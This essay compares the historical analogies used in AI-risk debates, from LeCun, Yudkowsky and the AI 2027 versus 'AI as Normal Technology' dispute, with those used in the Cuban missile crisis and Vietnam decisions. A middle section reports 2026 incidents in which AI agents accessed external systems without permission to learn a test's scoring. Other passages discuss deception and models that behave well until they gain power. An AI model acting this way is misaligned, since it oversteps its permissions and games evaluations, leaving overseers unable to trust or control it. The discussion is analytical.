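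LeCun's turbojet comparison also applied only to AI systems that nobody had yet built, a limit his audience could easily miss. He told Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT, which companies were already selling, were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. He said his own design for such a system would be safe because engineers would build objectives and limits into it, but he did not know whether it would work. Byrnes thought the safety of this design was the main crux. He had technical reasons to believe that it would produce an AI that pursued its own interests, and expected that if LeCun accepted those reasons, many of his other arguments would no longer hold.

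Byrnes saw another confusion in LeCun's argument. Fires seldom spread through modern cities because people like the fire chief think about them constantly, but an outside observer may conclude that fires are not much of a problem. Bengio made nearly the same point on stage when he told LeCun that proposing solutions meant admitting there was a problem to solve. The good safety record of aircraft is therefore no reason to worry less about AI, since worry about crashes helped produce that record.

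### An objection to both comparisons

In January 2024 Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics and pace of AI progress, published the essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*. He collected remarks by well-known people that compared AI to things such as aliens and octopuses. Barnett accepted that analogies can help explain an idea, but he complained that people keep using them as arguments, and that this gives listeners the false impression that someone has a detailed, credible model of how AI will behave.

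He also objected that the comparisons leave out AI's human origins. An alien would arrive with its own history, whereas AI systems learn from human writing, and people build them for human purposes, test them, and decide which ones to keep. They will also develop within our society. Mentioning only these facts could make AI sound friendly, just as the other comparisons make it sound strange.

Barnett's objection to comparing AI to a species resembles Yudkowsky's objection to reference class tennis, although the two men disagree about the danger. It applies at least as well to comparisons with toasters and turbojets. A sceptic of AI risk who dismisses species comparisons as worthless because nobody has a model of future AI must also accept that nobody has a model showing future AI to be safe.

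Byrnes had already offered a reason to keep some loose comparisons. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, everyone would agree that the aliens might wipe us out, even though we would have no tested mathematical model for estimating the probability. The nearest thing to evidence would be that species on Earth have sometimes wiped each other out. Byrnes admitted that this would be weak evidence, but argued that it would still be wrong to call the probability "obviously negligible".

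The gorilla example works as a reply to Mitchell, who had asked for scientific evidence of the threat, because a weak precedent can be enough to show that a possibility deserves attention, though not much more. Barnett could accept the example and still say that it provides no evidence about whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 90 percent, which is what people disagree about once they agree that the possibility deserves attention.

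### Machines that nobody designed

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a figure close to the top of that range in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and used both kinds of comparison. Their main objection to treating AI as an ordinary machine is that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them. A developer writes the program that adjusts the network's numbers during training, but does not choose the numbers and cannot tell from them what the system will do.

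To explain why this is dangerous, they turned to biology. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to eat energy-rich food because it helped them to survive and have children. Their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories, which satisfy the taste and defeat its original purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in the same way. An AI would acquire preferences that lead to good behaviour during training, and these would come apart from what its developers wanted once it had more options. (Christiano and Yudkowsky had used human evolution mainly as evidence about speed.)

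They chose different engineering precedents from LeCun's. Engineers cannot bring a space probe back for repairs if it fails after launch, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand opponents who look for the one case the designer forgot. In their view, AI combines these difficulties. Developers can learn from failures only while their systems are too weak to kill everyone, and the methods they develop during that period have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do so.

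The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the risk seriously, objected to the comparison with evolution because evolution could not look ahead, while developers can observe a model in a huge variety of situations, retrain it when they dislike what they see, and study its insides. He also thought the idea of a single decisive test assumed a sudden jump in ability. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, similarly complained that its argument needs an intelligence explosion or something like it, which the authors hardly defend.

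These are strong objections to the claim that disaster is nearly certain. If progress is gradual, the first system capable of killing everyone will closely resemble an earlier one that was not quite capable, and developers will have had some chance to study that earlier system. But MacAskill's point about testing is weaker if a model can detect when it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires less than he suggests, since many small steps can still take developers past the dangerous point if they don't know where it is or if competition keeps them from stopping.

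The book also led to a more careful audience survey than the vote in Toronto. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people the same questions before and after a talk, conversation and question session about the book at Harvard in March 2026. They matched the two sets of answers for 89 people, so they could see how far each person had moved. They asked how likely it was that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, which is more precise than asking whether AI poses a threat. But people who go to an event about such a book are not a random sample, and Soares also co-wrote the book.

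### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had accessed external computer systems without permission, mostly during tests or training. METR investigated the largest case and reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

METR's finding fits Bengio's argument fairly well. The agents broke in because it served their assigned task, though nobody had asked them to. The finding gives less support to the gorilla problem, because the agents were apparently pursuing a score rather than food, territory or survival. It also fits poorly with Andreessen's toaster comparison, since a toaster does not take steps its user never asked for.

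The heads of the companies drew conclusions about policy, not about whether AI resembles a species or a machine. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Mark Zuckerberg implied, according to ETV Bharat, that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. LeCun had predicted such behaviour in 2023, when he said that companies would have no incentive to build dangerous machines.

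OpenAI's response looks much like what happened to the Comet, which returned to service in March 1954 and was grounded again after another crash. OpenAI paused some training in August, resumed, and then stopped more of it in September after another incident. LeCun could say that engineers learn this way and that the failures were survivable. Tegmark could answer that the second pause shows how hard it is to fix a fault before anyone understands its cause. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but the engineers who returned the Comet to service were presumably confident too.

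## The dispute over AI as a "normal technology", 2025–2026

LeCun compared AI to turbojets to argue that engineers could make it safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, used the history of technology to estimate how quickly AI will change the world, and they expect the change to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025.

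About two weeks earlier, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. In a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers treated the two documents as rival forecasts.

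### Forty years of dynamos

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that AI will probably spread as those did, and that people should treat it as a tool they can control rather than as something like a new species.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps in technological change. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is its wider spread through society, which may require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan used the example of programming, where language models are the new method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters make simple apps with it. Each step has its own speed limit,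 so invention can be rapid while economic change is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity of American factories in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that the gains from electrification hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened.

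The reason for the delay matters more than its length. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line. This required new buildings, different training and hiring, and more autonomy for workers, and firms had to experiment to find out what worked.

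Narayanan and Kapoor add computers and the internet, which also took several decades, but three technologies give only a weak base rate. Electrification is more useful as an example of a mechanism, because researchers can check whether offices that buy AI also have to reorganise before they benefit. One difference is that an AI system might help with the reorganisation, for example by suggesting a better floor plan, which a dynamo could not do.

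### What follows for risk

If AI spreads slowly, governments will have time to deal with accidents as they did with earlier technologies. Competition once led the owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants to neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stop competing this way when regulators make them bear the consequences of their failures. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo got ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

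Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents, rather than the common comparison to nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. The comparison depends on excluding military AI, which they do explicitly. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, objected that armies rely on the same AI companies as everyone else, citing $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department had just signed with four of them.

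Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear that an AI will work against its makers with a causal argument about organisations. They argue that a system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone gives it important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never be given important decisions. However, an AI that behaved well until it had power would pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They recommend what they call resilience, preparing society to absorb many kinds of shock, over policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies.

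They also write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating AI risk. This is compatible with the essay's comparisons to past technologies. Forecasters can look at how long earlier technologies took to spread through society, but none of those technologies has taken control away from humanity, so there are no past cases from which to estimate that risk. The history of electricity therefore can't show that the risk is small. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, makes a related complaint, that AI may have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier technologies.

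### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Scott Alexander and his co-authors replied for the AI Futures Project in July 2025, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They reject the comparison with the prediction software of the 2010s and say almost nothing about electric factories. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of such software, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, designed to detect sepsis, missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

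Alexander and his colleagues call this evidence a relic. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can just type a question into ChatGPT. They argue that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, will set the pace of adoption. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on Musk's site X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and was soon back in service with millions of users.

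They also dispute the lesson of self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so they think the delay shows how much data current AI systems need, and they see no reason why future systems should need as much. A commenter made the good objection that people may learn to steer quickly because evolution had already given them most of the necessary skills, in which case an AI couldn't close the gap just by using data better.

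The AI Futures Project's fullest historical comparison is with the first weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who saw infections multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, from "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make the base-raters' mistake when they treat AI takeover as a "speculative" risk. It argues that choosing COVID over a scare that came to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, is not unfair, because it only wants people to weigh uncertain dangers instead of acting as if they were certainly safe.

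The single case of COVID is enough to show that a danger can be real before anyone can prove it, though not that AI is such a danger. The growthers also had more direct evidence than people worried about AI have. They used counts of infections to predict more infections, whereas AI test scores measure something very different from a loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero, and they contrast such risks with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are also disputed, and that the middle half of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 between 16 and 40 percent. One nuclear war in 80 years implies a risk of about 1.25 percent a year, or 27 percent over 25 years, which falls within that range. The AI Futures Project argues that no sensible forecaster would stop at this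 base rate, since it would not change even if a president announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war. The contrast is therefore a matter of degree, as the group says, but the difference is considerable, because forecasters of nuclear war can start from one past case and forecasters of AI takeover have none.

### Where history drops out

The AI Futures Project offers no precedent for its central claim. It expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years, and to become so capable that calculations based on slow adoption no longer matter. Most firms would not have to adopt AI quickly for this to happen, because the users who matter most in the scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own products, so the delays that held back factory owners hardly apply to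 them. Once they had superintelligence, it could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

This is a direct answer to the comparison with electricity, and it is essentially Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about machines that take over the work of inventing. Alexander and his colleagues do not expect a sudden jump. They compare their forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

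Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, saying that the reply mostly talked past them. They do not regard self-improvement as a crux, because they think the main limits on AI are external ones, such as regulation, institutions and the need for real-world testing, which an AI cannot remove by improving its own design. In a footnote they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems did achieve self-improvement.

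By then both sides were relying mainly on causal arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor called their causal framework the core of the thesis, and the comparison with electricity had become an illustration of it.

The two sides disagreed even about how much doctors already used AI. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Much of doctors' other use of AI was for tasks such as transcribing notes. Even within one profession, "using AI" can mean very different things.

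Another study found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But people used AI for just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. From this the study estimated a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an hour of work with it about 25 percent more productive. The AI Futures Project answered that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

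### The joint statement

On 12 November 2025 *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty in 2021 when they tried to find something to bet on.

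Much of the statement depends on its concept of *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology before it, and would not be one if it arrived within ten years. | Whether it is likely to arrive that soon |
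| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | How much this shows about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail at booking a flight in 2029. | Whether the fix takes five to ten years or much longer |
| Alignment, or making AI behave as people intend | Nobody has solved it, and current AI should not control critical systems. | Whether other safeguards could hold against strong AGI |
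| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. | Whether automation would produce rapid progress |

They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that its spread through the economy was generally good, that governments needed more expertise, and that AI companies needed more outside scrutiny.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, despite the title of their scenario, *AI 2027*. The statement in Asterisk gives their median dates as 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When they published the scenario, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubted that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from the real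 world, which would limit its speed.

The statement went beyond reference class tennis, because both sides accepted electricity and the internet as precedents up to a certain point and agreed on what would make those precedents stop applying. Neither side conceded much, though, since a system that by definition adapts as well as the best humans, and does nearly everything faster and more cheaply, is not much like those earlier technologies.

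The agreed test is also slow, and one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within a decade, their view has failed or stopped being useful. Suppose that one forecaster gives this a 50 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent (an invented figure, since Narayanan and Kapoor give none). If it happens, the odds should shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If it does not, they should shift towards the second by only 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. Ten years without strong AGI in use would therefore not refute *AI 2027*. According to the statement, earlier signs were needed and work on measurements to supply them was under way, but it did not propose any.

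### Adoption by 2026

The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a fairly steady rate. Among American firms, this ratio for AI rose from 18/82 to 22/78, or about 46 percent a year. For electric motors in factories, it rose from about 5/95 to 50/50 in two decades, or about 16 percent a year. If both rates are typical, AI is spreading two to three times as fast as factory electrification did, and half of American firms would be using it a little over three years after reaching 22 percent. But David's figures for electric motors measure the share of factory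 power that was electric, whereas a firm can count as an AI user while hardly relying on AI. The comparison therefore overstates how fast AI is spreading relative to electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to counting users instead of hours of use.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is closer to what *AI as Normal Technology* predicted. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating earnings stayed at 37 percent. This may resemble the early electrification of factories, when owners installed electric power long before it brought large productivity gains.

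Programming is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because AI is especially good at it and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they describe such work as a sandwich in which people decide what to make, make it, and deliver it to users. They argue that AI speeds up the middle layer, while the outer two are hard to automate for reasons that better AI alone won't overcome. Demirer, Musolff and Yang similarly found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

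A simple model shows how this can happen. If coding makes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

times as fast. An increase of 180 percent means *s* = 2.8, and releases rise by 30 percent if *c* is about 0.36. With the same *c*, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would take as long as before. (This treats the highest figure for coding activity as a measure of speed, so it is only an illustration.)

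*AI 2027* is consistent with all of this. The joint statement says that AI will spread gradually until strong AGI, and *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will do the other 64 percent as well. The figures count against Alexander's suggestion that AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever, at least if spreading includes changing how firms work. They provide little evidence about whether AI will automate its own development.

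Evidence on jobs is also mixed. Willison (2026), discussing the essay on software engineers, notes that the data still do not show AI causing mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) likewise found no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most vulnerable prediction, made in 2025, was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that small gifts to charity were a poor test because people often give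 voluntarily. The results still weaken their more general claim that skilled humans are already close to the limit of persuasion.

### Can AI do the research?

The bottleneck formula also applies to AI research. If AI did 90 percent of the research instantly, the whole would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent it would go 100 times as fast. People who disagree about whether AI can do all of the research or only nearly all of it are therefore also disagreeing about whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

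Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The present effect could therefore be modest even though the trend is very steep. Supporters of the "normal technology" view can emphasise the modest effect, and their critics can emphasise the trend.

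Narayanan and Kapoor helped to devise a more independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both attempts. An August article about the study in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argued that earlier tests had used narrow tasks where success is easy to check, whereas researchers often have to abandon a promising idea and start again. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have judged the agents by how closely they followed the graders' own approach. But other researchers can repeat the test on new papers and new models, and a run of successes would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that self-improving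 AI is still far off. It would be weaker evidence against their main thesis, which they say does not depend on that view.

The two groups still disagree about policy. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and used its subtitle to urge readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes such an intervention. According to Semafor, the plan calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also want openness and dispersed power, but in 2025 they warned that drastic measures against superintelligence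 would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

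## Rival historical analogies in American foreign policy, 1962 and 1965

Officials deciding whether to use force also argue over precedents, and these arguments are unusually well documented for two American decisions. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had to respond to the nuclear missiles the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. In July 1965 his successor, Lyndon Johnson, had to decide whether to send a large army to South Vietnam. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, and minutes and memoranda survive from both administrations, so historians can check which past events each official cited and what he wanted to do.

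### Munich and Pearl Harbor

By 19 October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers favoured either bombing the missile sites in Cuba without warning, perhaps followed by an invasion, or blockading the island, which would stop further weapons from arriving but would not remove those already there. Kennedy met his military chiefs that morning, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) includes the transcript. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him that a blockade would lead right into war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding a war, which began a year later anyway. Kennedy did not reply to the remark, which was also personal because, as History News Network points out, his father had supported appeasement as ambassador to Britain and everyone at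 the table knew it.

LeMay predicted that Soviet leaders would push harder if they met weakness and retreat if they met force. He cited the American landing in Lebanon in 1958, which the Soviets had not resisted. Kennedy compared the crisis to 1956, when Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary while Britain, France and Israel were attacking Egypt, and the divided West did nothing effective to stop them. He feared that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets a similar opening to seize West Berlin, and that Europeans would blame trigger-happy Americans for losing it.

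Each man was relying on a single case. Kennedy had considered a longer record three days earlier, in a discussion transcribed in Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. He said the Soviets had backed down over Taiwan in 1958 and had agreed to a cease-fire in Laos, and he could recall no provocation as clear as the missiles in Cuba since their blockade of Berlin in 1948. LeMay could have used this record of mostly cautious behavior, but Kennedy mentioned it because the missiles did not fit it. Since the pattern had just failed to predict what the Soviets did, it was a doubtful guide to what they would do next.

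Opponents of an air strike on Cuba compared it to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor on Sunday 7 December 1941. Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, raised the comparison on the first day of discussions, saying that a surprise attack frightened him because of what might follow. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote the next day that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for Pearl Harbor. On 18 October he told Kennedy that people might expect a surprise attack from the Soviet Union but not from America. When the group discussed bombing Cuba on a Sunday, Kennedy remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages".

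Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, is the best-known person to have made the Pearl Harbor comparison. According to minutes taken on 19 October by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, and reproduced in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Kennedy said that a strike would be very difficult for the president "with all the memory of Pearl Harbor", and that for 175 years America had not been that kind of country. On 21 October, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he gave the same reason for not launching an attack the next morning.

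In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy recalls passing his brother, President Kennedy, a note saying that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. A historian of the tapes, writing for History News Network, argues that nobody should still treat the book as a reliable account of the meetings. In the recordings, Robert Kennedy is less consistent. He objected to attacking without warning but was quite willing to use force. On 16 October he wondered aloud whether the government could find a pretext for war, and suggested that it might "sink the Maine again or something". (The *Maine* was an American warship that blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, and many Americans blamed Spain and demanded war.) On 19 October he said that it would be better for their children and grandchildren to stand up to the Soviet threat now.

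Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who wanted an immediate air strike, dismissed the comparison with Pearl Harbor in a 1969 article for *Esquire*. He argued that Japan had struck without provocation or warning thousands of miles from its own shores, whereas the Soviet Union had secretly placed missiles ninety miles from Florida and Washington had given it plenty of warning. These differences are important to whether a strike would have been justified. But Ball was at least as worried about whether America's allies would think it was justified, and the differences offer less reassurance about that.

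LeMay used Munich to predict how an enemy would behave, while Ball and Robert Kennedy used Pearl Harbor mainly to judge what the United States could decently do. An official could therefore accept both comparisons and conclude that the country had to act firmly but give a warning first. Robert Kennedy and several others came close to this position in supporting a blockade that would also serve as an ultimatum. LeMay had compared the blockade to Munich, but when the president announced it on television on 22 October, he defended it with much the same history, telling viewers that the lesson of the 1930s was that unchecked aggression leads to war.

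It is hard to say how much either precedent influenced the choice. At the meeting on 20 October where Kennedy settled on a blockade, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, listed four advantages of that option. One was that it avoided a surprise attack, which he called contrary to American tradition. The others were that it would cause the least trouble with allies, that it suited a leader of the free world, and that it was less likely to provoke a Soviet response that escalated into general war. The minutes in Naftali and Zelikow also record his estimate that a strike would destroy at most two thirds of the missiles, which was a strong reason for caution even without the Pearl Harbor analogy.

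Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. LeMay had been wrong that a blockade would lead right into war, but the outcome fits either side's explanation of why Khrushchev retreated. LeMay's supporters could still say that Khrushchev faced overwhelming force, and Kennedy's could say that he had time and was offered something in exchange.

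### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In 1965 American officials disagreed about what kind of war they were in. The government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, a Communist insurgency that North Vietnam supplied and reinforced. If the North was invading its neighbour, the obvious precedent was Korea, where an American-led force under the United Nations had saved the South from a northern invasion in 1950. If South Vietnamese were rebelling against a government that foreigners kept in power, the war looked more like the one France had lost in the same country. France had fought the Viet Minh, the Communist-led independence movement, for more than seven years, and agreed to leave soon after its fortress at Dien Bien Phu fell in May 1954.

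President Johnson presented the Vietnam War to the public as an invasion. *Vietnam & Cold War*, the historian KC Johnson's collection of documents, includes the president's argument that North Vietnam had attacked an independent nation with encouragement from China, which the United Nations had condemned for aggression in Korea. In July 1965 the president told reporters that Hitler's success at Munich had only fed his appetite. Officials made the same comparison in private. At a White House meeting that month, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked whether his colleagues couldn't see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich".

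Ball had rejected the Korean comparison since 1961. *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) reports that he argued the United States would be entangling itself in a revolution with strong anticolonial overtones, not "repelling overt invasion". He reminded President Kennedy of the French defeat and warned that within five years there would be 300,000 American soldiers in the paddies and jungles. Kennedy told him he was crazy, but at the end of 1966 there were about 385,000 American soldiers in Vietnam.

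In October 1964 Ball listed five differences between the two wars in a long memorandum.

| | Korea, 1950 | South Vietnam, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A clear United Nations mandate | Requests from Saigon and an Asian defence treaty |
| Allies | Many countries helped | No substantial help from anyone |
| Local government | Stable | Chaotic |
| Population | Newly independent and fresh for a war | Tired after almost twenty years of fighting |
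| Form of attack | About 100,000 troops crossed a border | Slow infiltration that many countries took for an internal revolt |

The first two differences affected how the rest of the world would see the war, and the other three affected whether the United States could win it. The form of attack was probably the most important. An army defending a border can push the invader back across it and stop, as the Americans eventually did in Korea, but there is no such line when the army is fighting guerrillas in thousands of villages. If the local government is weak, the army also has nobody to hand the villages over to.

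People who agreed that Korea was the right precedent still drew different lessons from it. NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case on these decisions, shows both sides using it and asks students to explain why there were so many contradictory "lessons of Korea". Some officials remembered that South Korea had survived. Others remembered that China had sent a huge army into the war when American troops advanced towards its border. A third group concluded that the United States should never again fight a land war in Asia. That July, Bundy (1965) listed objections to escalation, including the complaint that the country was doing what General MacArthur, the first commander in Korea, had warned against.

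By late June, Johnson was close to deciding to raise American troop strength from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to the Pentagon's own history of the war in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. Ball (1965), in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, urged a negotiated way out. He told the president that nobody could promise victory, "no matter how many hundred thousand white, foreign troops we deploy". The words "white, foreign" brought back the French comparison, since they described what the American and French armies would have in common.

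### Bundy on the French precedent

In February, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had recommended a policy of "sustained reprisal" by air and sea against North Vietnam. On 30 June he wrote a memorandum on whether the French precedent was a useful analogy, comparing Vietnamese politics, the fighting, and opinion at home in the two periods. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), the full text hosted by Digital History, concludes that despite "superficial similarities" the two situations were not fundamentally analogous.

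| Subject | Bundy's difference in June 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | France wanted to restore colonial rule. America was answering a call for help. | America took no colony, but the southern government never managed to survive without it. |
| Nationalism | France opposed it. A non-Communist revolution was under way in the South. | No government that came out of it won enough support to defeat the Communists. |
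| Opinion at home | The French were deeply divided. 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. | By August 1968 a majority told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake. |
| Political stability | French governments kept falling. America was strong and generally united. | Johnson gave up running for re-election in March 1968. |
| Scale of fighting | France had fought far larger battles than any so far in the American war. | Nearly 17,000 Americans died in 1968 alone. |
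| Remaining options | France had run out of them. America had not. | America sent over 500,000 troops and bombed heavily for years, then withdrew in 1973. |

Most of these differences were real when Bundy wrote, but he compared the last year of the French war with the first months of large-scale American fighting. Public opinion, casualties and remaining options all tend to get worse as a war goes on, so a country that has just begun a war will usually look better placed than one about to lose. France in 1947 would have been a fairer comparison for the United States in 1965.

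Bundy's troop comparison also depended heavily on which forces he counted. The French and their local allies had 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, an advantage of about 1.3 to 1. The Americans and South Vietnamese had a larger advantage of about 1.6 to 1, with 320,000 men against as many as 194,000 Viet Cong. But Bundy also noted that North Vietnam had a regular army of over 300,000. If all of it joined the war, the Americans and their allies would be outnumbered by about 3 to 2 unless they brought in more men. Hanoi did send growing numbers of these troops south, and Washington sent reinforcements.

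Bundy's explanation of the French defeat was less comforting than his conclusion. France could have replaced the men it lost at Dien Bien Phu and fought on for months or years, he wrote, but "Paris lacked the will". If so, the outcome depended on patience at home, and the favourable opinion polls were the most important difference on his list and the one most likely to change. In early 1968 the Communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. They suffered heavy losses and soon lost almost everything they had taken, but American confidence in the war never recovered.

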